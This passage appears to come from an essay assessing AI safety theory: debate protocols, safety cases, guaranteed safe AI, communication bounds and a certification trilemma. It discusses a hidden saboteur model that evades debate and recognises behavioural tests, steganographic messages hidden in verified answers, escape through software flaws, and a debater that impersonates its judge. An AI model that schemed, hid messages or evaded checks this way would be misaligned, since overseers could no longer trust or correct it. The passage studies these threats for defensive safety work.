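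A fitted curve gives developers a number to compare with new results, which the debate theorems mostly don't provide. But 51.7% is an estimate, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A proved bound covers every opponent, including those using untried strategies, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas the curve describes only the models and games that went into it, and those models were following instructions to deceive. More data of the same kind would reduce the random error but wouldn't cover new strategies.

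A new strategy can quickly change a trend, as in Kenton and colleagues' training run without a critic. Alice's accuracy rose at first, and a curve fitted just before she learned to impersonate the judge would have predicted further improvement.

### Measured and unmeasured quantities

| Quantity | Best measurement found | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges' error rate | 42.4% after debate (Carro and colleagues); 29.9% (Rahman and colleagues) | Unfamiliar science topics; claims about COVID-19 |
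| AI judges' error rate | 9.6% after debate, from 15.2% before (Carro and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 on the same science topics |
| Judges' error rate on final subclaims | None found | |
| Wrong answers after debate training | 25.3% at best (Kenton and colleagues) | Maths problems, weaker AI judge, short critiques |
| Advantage of arguing for the truth | About 15 percentage points (Carro and colleagues); manipulative style shifts verdicts by 8.6 points (Liu and colleagues) | Human judges; debaters not trained to win |
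| K | None found | |
| ρ | None found | |
| Usable depth | No figure for levels of subclaims; one rebuttal helped a weakened judge (Kenton and colleagues) | Maths problems, with no recursive subclaims |
| Distance from equilibrium | No figure; win rates fairly stable after 40% of training (Kenton and colleagues) | Comparison with nearby versions of the same model |
| Overseer's success at a 400-point gap | 51.7% in debate (Engels and colleagues) | Extrapolated from models within 274 points of each other |

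## What are these theorems good for when they give no number?

The debate theorems can help researchers reject a protocol before training a model with it, and they identify quantities that need measuring. They can't establish that a particular system is safe. Safety engineers from other industries want developers to manage risk throughout a system's life, while supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs that yield an actual probability. Other theorists have proved that some kinds of alignment or certification are impossible or require very large resources. Most of these results also omit constants, and they rule out less than their titles suggest.

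### Choosing protocols and finding assumptions

UK AISI's alignment team treats a theorem as only one part of a safety case. The team sketches a whole case, then looks for steps that nobody can yet support. It tries to turn each gap into a problem that specialists in fields such as game theory or cognitive science could solve without studying the whole argument. One such problem, from the sketch for debate, is to find inputs that would make a model behave badly. A solution would be useful even if debate failed. One commenter who didn't expect debate to work welcomed the agenda for this reason.

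Theory has already ruled out some designs, such as relying on a single prover for every computation that consults people. Growth rates can also answer some questions without constants. For prover-estimator debate with halving, the proven bound on computation grows faster than the transcript's length, so a better constant would only delay the point at which the bound exceeds that length.

However, people debating physics questions, rather than theorists, discovered the most important failure, which is obfuscated arguments. UK AISI cites this as an example of what experiments can reveal.

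Identifying an assumption also helps only if someone tests it. In the agenda, the team asks whether stability is a problem in practice, and suggests making small changes to people's or models' answers to see how much the conclusions change. The team expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater might misinterpret the question at the start, and no later evidence would correct that. The team hopes to adapt threshold theorems, which show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one. But without measurements of ρ, researchers don't know how much of this work is necessary.

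### When can two arguments support each other?

Like a repeated check, a second argument reduces risk only if it's unlikely to fail together with the first. How much overlap a developer can tolerate depends on how strong the arguments are.

If two arguments fail with probabilities a and b, the chance that both fail is close to a·b only when the chance of a shared failure is small compared with a·b. Stronger arguments therefore need much stricter independence. If each argument fails 20% of the time, a 0.1% chance of shared failure hardly matters. If each fails 1% of the time, the same 0.1% raises the chance that both fail from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

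Some overlaps, such as a reliance on the same human judges, are easy to find by listing each argument's assumptions.

The arguments have to work against the models that would do harm, so independence on average isn't enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training produces a model that wants to sabotage research and hides this. It might defeat the debate argument 90% of the time by never trying certain strategies, and defeat behavioural tests 90% of the time by recognising them. The debate argument alone leaves a 4.5% chance of an undetected saboteur. Adding the tests reduces this only to 4.05%, even if the two methods miss saboteurs independently, and however well they work on harmless models.

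UK AISI proposes a stress test in which a red team trains a model to have misaligned goals, and other researchers then apply an alignment method without knowing what the red team did. A developer could use such models to check whether two methods miss the same ones. If each method misses 20 models out of 100, independent methods would both miss about four. If they share 15 misses, the second method adds little.

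Such tests would be expensive because they need many models. If none of about 300 tested models gets past both methods, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such models would. The tested models would also have to resemble models that become misaligned without a red team's help.

### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to other industries, and that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. Their main complaint is about risk management, not the lack of numbers. They accept qualitative arguments and expect many quantitative methods, including formal verification, to work poorly on large neural networks.

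In established practice, engineers first list hazards, or potential sources of harm. They eliminate those they can, reduce the probability or severity of the rest, and record what remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case explains these decisions. By contrast, Feakins and colleagues found one AI safety case template that linked test evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

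The case study uses a standard type of diagram to argue that an AI system won't have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction and one in which it only appears to be aligned. For each event, it covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

They also work through the weapons risk in more detail. The training data contain too much dangerous information for a developer to remove all of it, so the developer trains the model on human preferences to make it refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules. Training on human preferences can also make a model more inclined to flatter users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

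This covers more of a system's life than a set of tests on a finished model, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small enough. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and say that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often people use the model and how much harm each failure could do.

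They recognise that a hazard such as human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and suggest the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This does not seem to solve the problem, because the principle lets an operator stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, and no cost is too high for reducing an infinite harm. Even if the harm is counted as eight billion deaths, reducing its probability by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths.

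The criticism that AI safety cases consider only deployment applies less to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued retraining. But a safety engineer would start earlier, perhaps by asking whether the agent should do research on its own successor at all.

In this kind of safety case, a debate theorem could be the reason for a design decision, such as using two debaters. Each of its assumptions could then go into a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions they require. An entry might be "judges share a mistaken belief", with a planned test and a person responsible for it. That seems a good use for a theorem that gives no number, as long as nobody treats a complete log as evidence of low risk.

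### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise description of what counts as safe, and a verifier. In one version, the AI system must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the action goes ahead only if the verifier accepts the proof. One of the co-authors later answered critics of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

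The world model can leave some quantities uncertain, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, it might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists might check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. This cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

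The result could be a risk bound. The reply's example is a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during operation. The reply distinguishes this from a proof of asymptotic convergence, which shows that an estimate would approach a correct bound with enough computation. At any finite point the estimate may still be too low, because the calculation may have missed some ways harm could happen. AISI's guarantees, which assume "enough resources", are closer to this weaker kind.

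The most common objection is that such proofs apply to a model of the world, which may be wrong. Andrew Dickson points out that engineers verified the Perseverance lander's software but not the physical process of landing on Mars. The reply is to monitor the real system and switch to a safer mode if it departs from the model's predictions. That helps only if the departure is visible before the harm occurs. An assessor also has to add the chance of an unsound world model to the proven 1% bound.

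Critics also doubt that such guarantees can cover long periods. One solution is to pair an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup can still recover the system after the next couple of steps.

A third objection is that a clever AI system could hide messages or harmful effects in answers that pass the checks. The proposed reply is to require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per question. Over 1,000 questions, it could convey at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, though a commenter noted that response times or energy use might leak more. But research papers rarely have a unique correct form, and if 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a paper would pass, the choice between them could carry 100 bits.

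In their reply, defenders of the approach accept that it doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language. They think it is more promising for power grids, supply chains and critical software. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the framework originated, thought even this was too optimistic and asked for a demonstration. The defenders expect AI tools to make the mathematics much less work, and AI systems have since become much better at formal proof. Dickson, however, expected most of the difficulty to be in modelling the world and specifying safety.

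For the research agent in an offline data centre, formal verification might help limit the risk of escape through a software flaw, since engineers can describe the permitted connections precisely. It is much less suited to preventing sabotage through false research, which is the harm that the debate argument addresses. A complete safety case would need both formal verification and the debate argument, and a proven bound on escape wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about sabotage.

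### How expensive is agreement?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication alignment requires. In the model, N people and AI systems have their own beliefs about M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. They exchange messages until every pair's estimates for each objective are very likely to be within ε of each other. For some starting beliefs, every possible method of communication needs

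Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε))

bits. The symbol Ω is the counterpart of O for lower bounds. An earlier version of the work, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, defines it as meaning that the cost is at least c₁ + c₂ · M · N² · log(1/ε) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The result assumes perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power, so the difficulty doesn't come from human error.

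The table sets c₂ to 1, ignores c₁ and uses ε = 1%.

| Objectives M | Participants N | Minimum communication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 270 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 66,000 bits (8 kilobytes) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 billion bits (0.8 gigabytes) |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 2 | 3.4 · 10³¹ bits |

Only the last row describes a serious obstacle, and nobody has proposed aligning a model to 2¹⁰⁰ separate objectives. If c₂ were a thousandth instead of 1, the second row would fall to 66 bits. Without knowing the constant, we can't use a lower bound to show that a task takes a lot of resources, or an upper bound to show that it takes few.

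Nayebi also proves a bound that grows with D, the number of states the world could be in. If D = 2¹⁰⁰, two participants with one objective and very different starting beliefs would need more than 10³⁰ bits of communication to agree. That would be prohibitive, but the bound applies only when each message changes beliefs by a limited amount and the participants first construct a shared starting belief. Participants who could group similar states together might avoid much of this communication.

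The gap between Nayebi's upper and lower bounds can be too wide to be much help to regulators setting risk thresholds, which is a use Nayebi suggests for them. Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched, but they match only up to an extra polynomial term, which can be large. With one objective, two participants, 1,000 states and a 10% tolerance for both ε and the probability of failure, the general lower bound is about 13 bits and the upper bound is about 1.3 million messages.

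The most dramatic figure is Nayebi's upper bound for two participants with limited computing power and one objective. It is about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to one protocol, in which the participants imitate perfect reasoners. That many steps would be enough, but a better protocol might need only a few.

Another of Nayebi's results is more useful in practice. If two sets of beliefs differ only about something that happens with probability ν, a method that relies on random samples needs on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about a million samples, roughly in line with the rule of three. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the most safety-critical situations instead of testing everything equally. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the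 constant in the bound.

These bounds don't transfer easily to debate. The 2025 version treats debate as requiring two debaters to agree exactly, but a dishonest debater never has to concede, and the debate ends when the judge reaches a verdict.

### The certification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a procedure that rejects every system is sound and fast.

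Part of the argument rests on established results about computation. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so it probably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can always decide such questions. Agarwal acknowledges that current language models aren't systems of this kind, because their context windows are limited.

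A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems might behave identically on all of them but differently elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 whenever their input, a number between 0 and 1, is above some threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but they give the same answers unless a test input falls between those values.

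This example exposes a gap in the proof. Agarwal defines a certification procedure as receiving the system itself, but the proof assumes it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A procedure that could read θ would only need to compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who couldn't read θ could separate the two example systems by testing the input 0.05.

Agarwal also proves that n tests leave a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide in which the procedure rejects aligned systems. The proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tests are fixed, but a real tester would normally know what standard the system had to meet.

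Agarwal's experiment with a very small network has a similar problem, because it shows the weakness of one checking method rather than a limit on certification. The method, which is fast and cautious, certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. But the network has only two inputs and 32 internal units. Each unit divides the plane of possible inputs along one line, and 32 lines create at most 529 regions. The output is a linear function in each region, so a computer could check them all exactly in a moment.

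The trilemma concerns procedures that have to work for every system, so it doesn't prevent a developer from designing a particular system whose safety can be proved. A regulator could also accept a procedure that sometimes rejects safe systems, which costs developers money but doesn't endanger anyone. And a risk bound allows some probability of error, so the trilemma doesn't rule it out. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify which of the three properties it gives up, what it still guarantees and what it leaves uncovered, and debate theorists could start doing this now.

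### Can anyone predict how many mistakes a model will make?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, study a bound on the number of mistakes instead of a probability. Their learner must reproduce the safest response to a dangerous request. For each candidate token, it predicts whether the token belongs in the response and then finds out whether the prediction was right. The bound is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner could make. Learning theorists call this number the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses.

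Spelda and Stritecky apply a theorem by Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor, even when given a complete table of tokens and responses. The theorem assumes that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices, which many theorists believe but nobody has proved.

The difficulty may well be real at practical sizes. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 safe responses, the most obvious search could take around 10³⁰ steps. But a safety case needs only an upper limit on the number of mistakes, and one is easy to find. If the learner always predicts what most of the remaining safe responses imply, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The learner can therefore make at most nine mistakes with 1,000 safe responses, and at most 29 with a billion. This is consistent with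 the theorem, which concerns how closely an algorithm can estimate the true value.

A developer could learn little about a deployed model from either number. A language model isn't the best possible learner, so it may make many more mistakes. Also, one wrong token might be harmless or might reverse the meaning of a safety instruction.

Spelda and Stritecky suggest that the unpredictability could protect users, because attackers can't calculate how to break a model's alignment either. This seems optimistic, since an attacker only needs a prompt that works and can find one without knowing the mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe automated searches that find such prompts.
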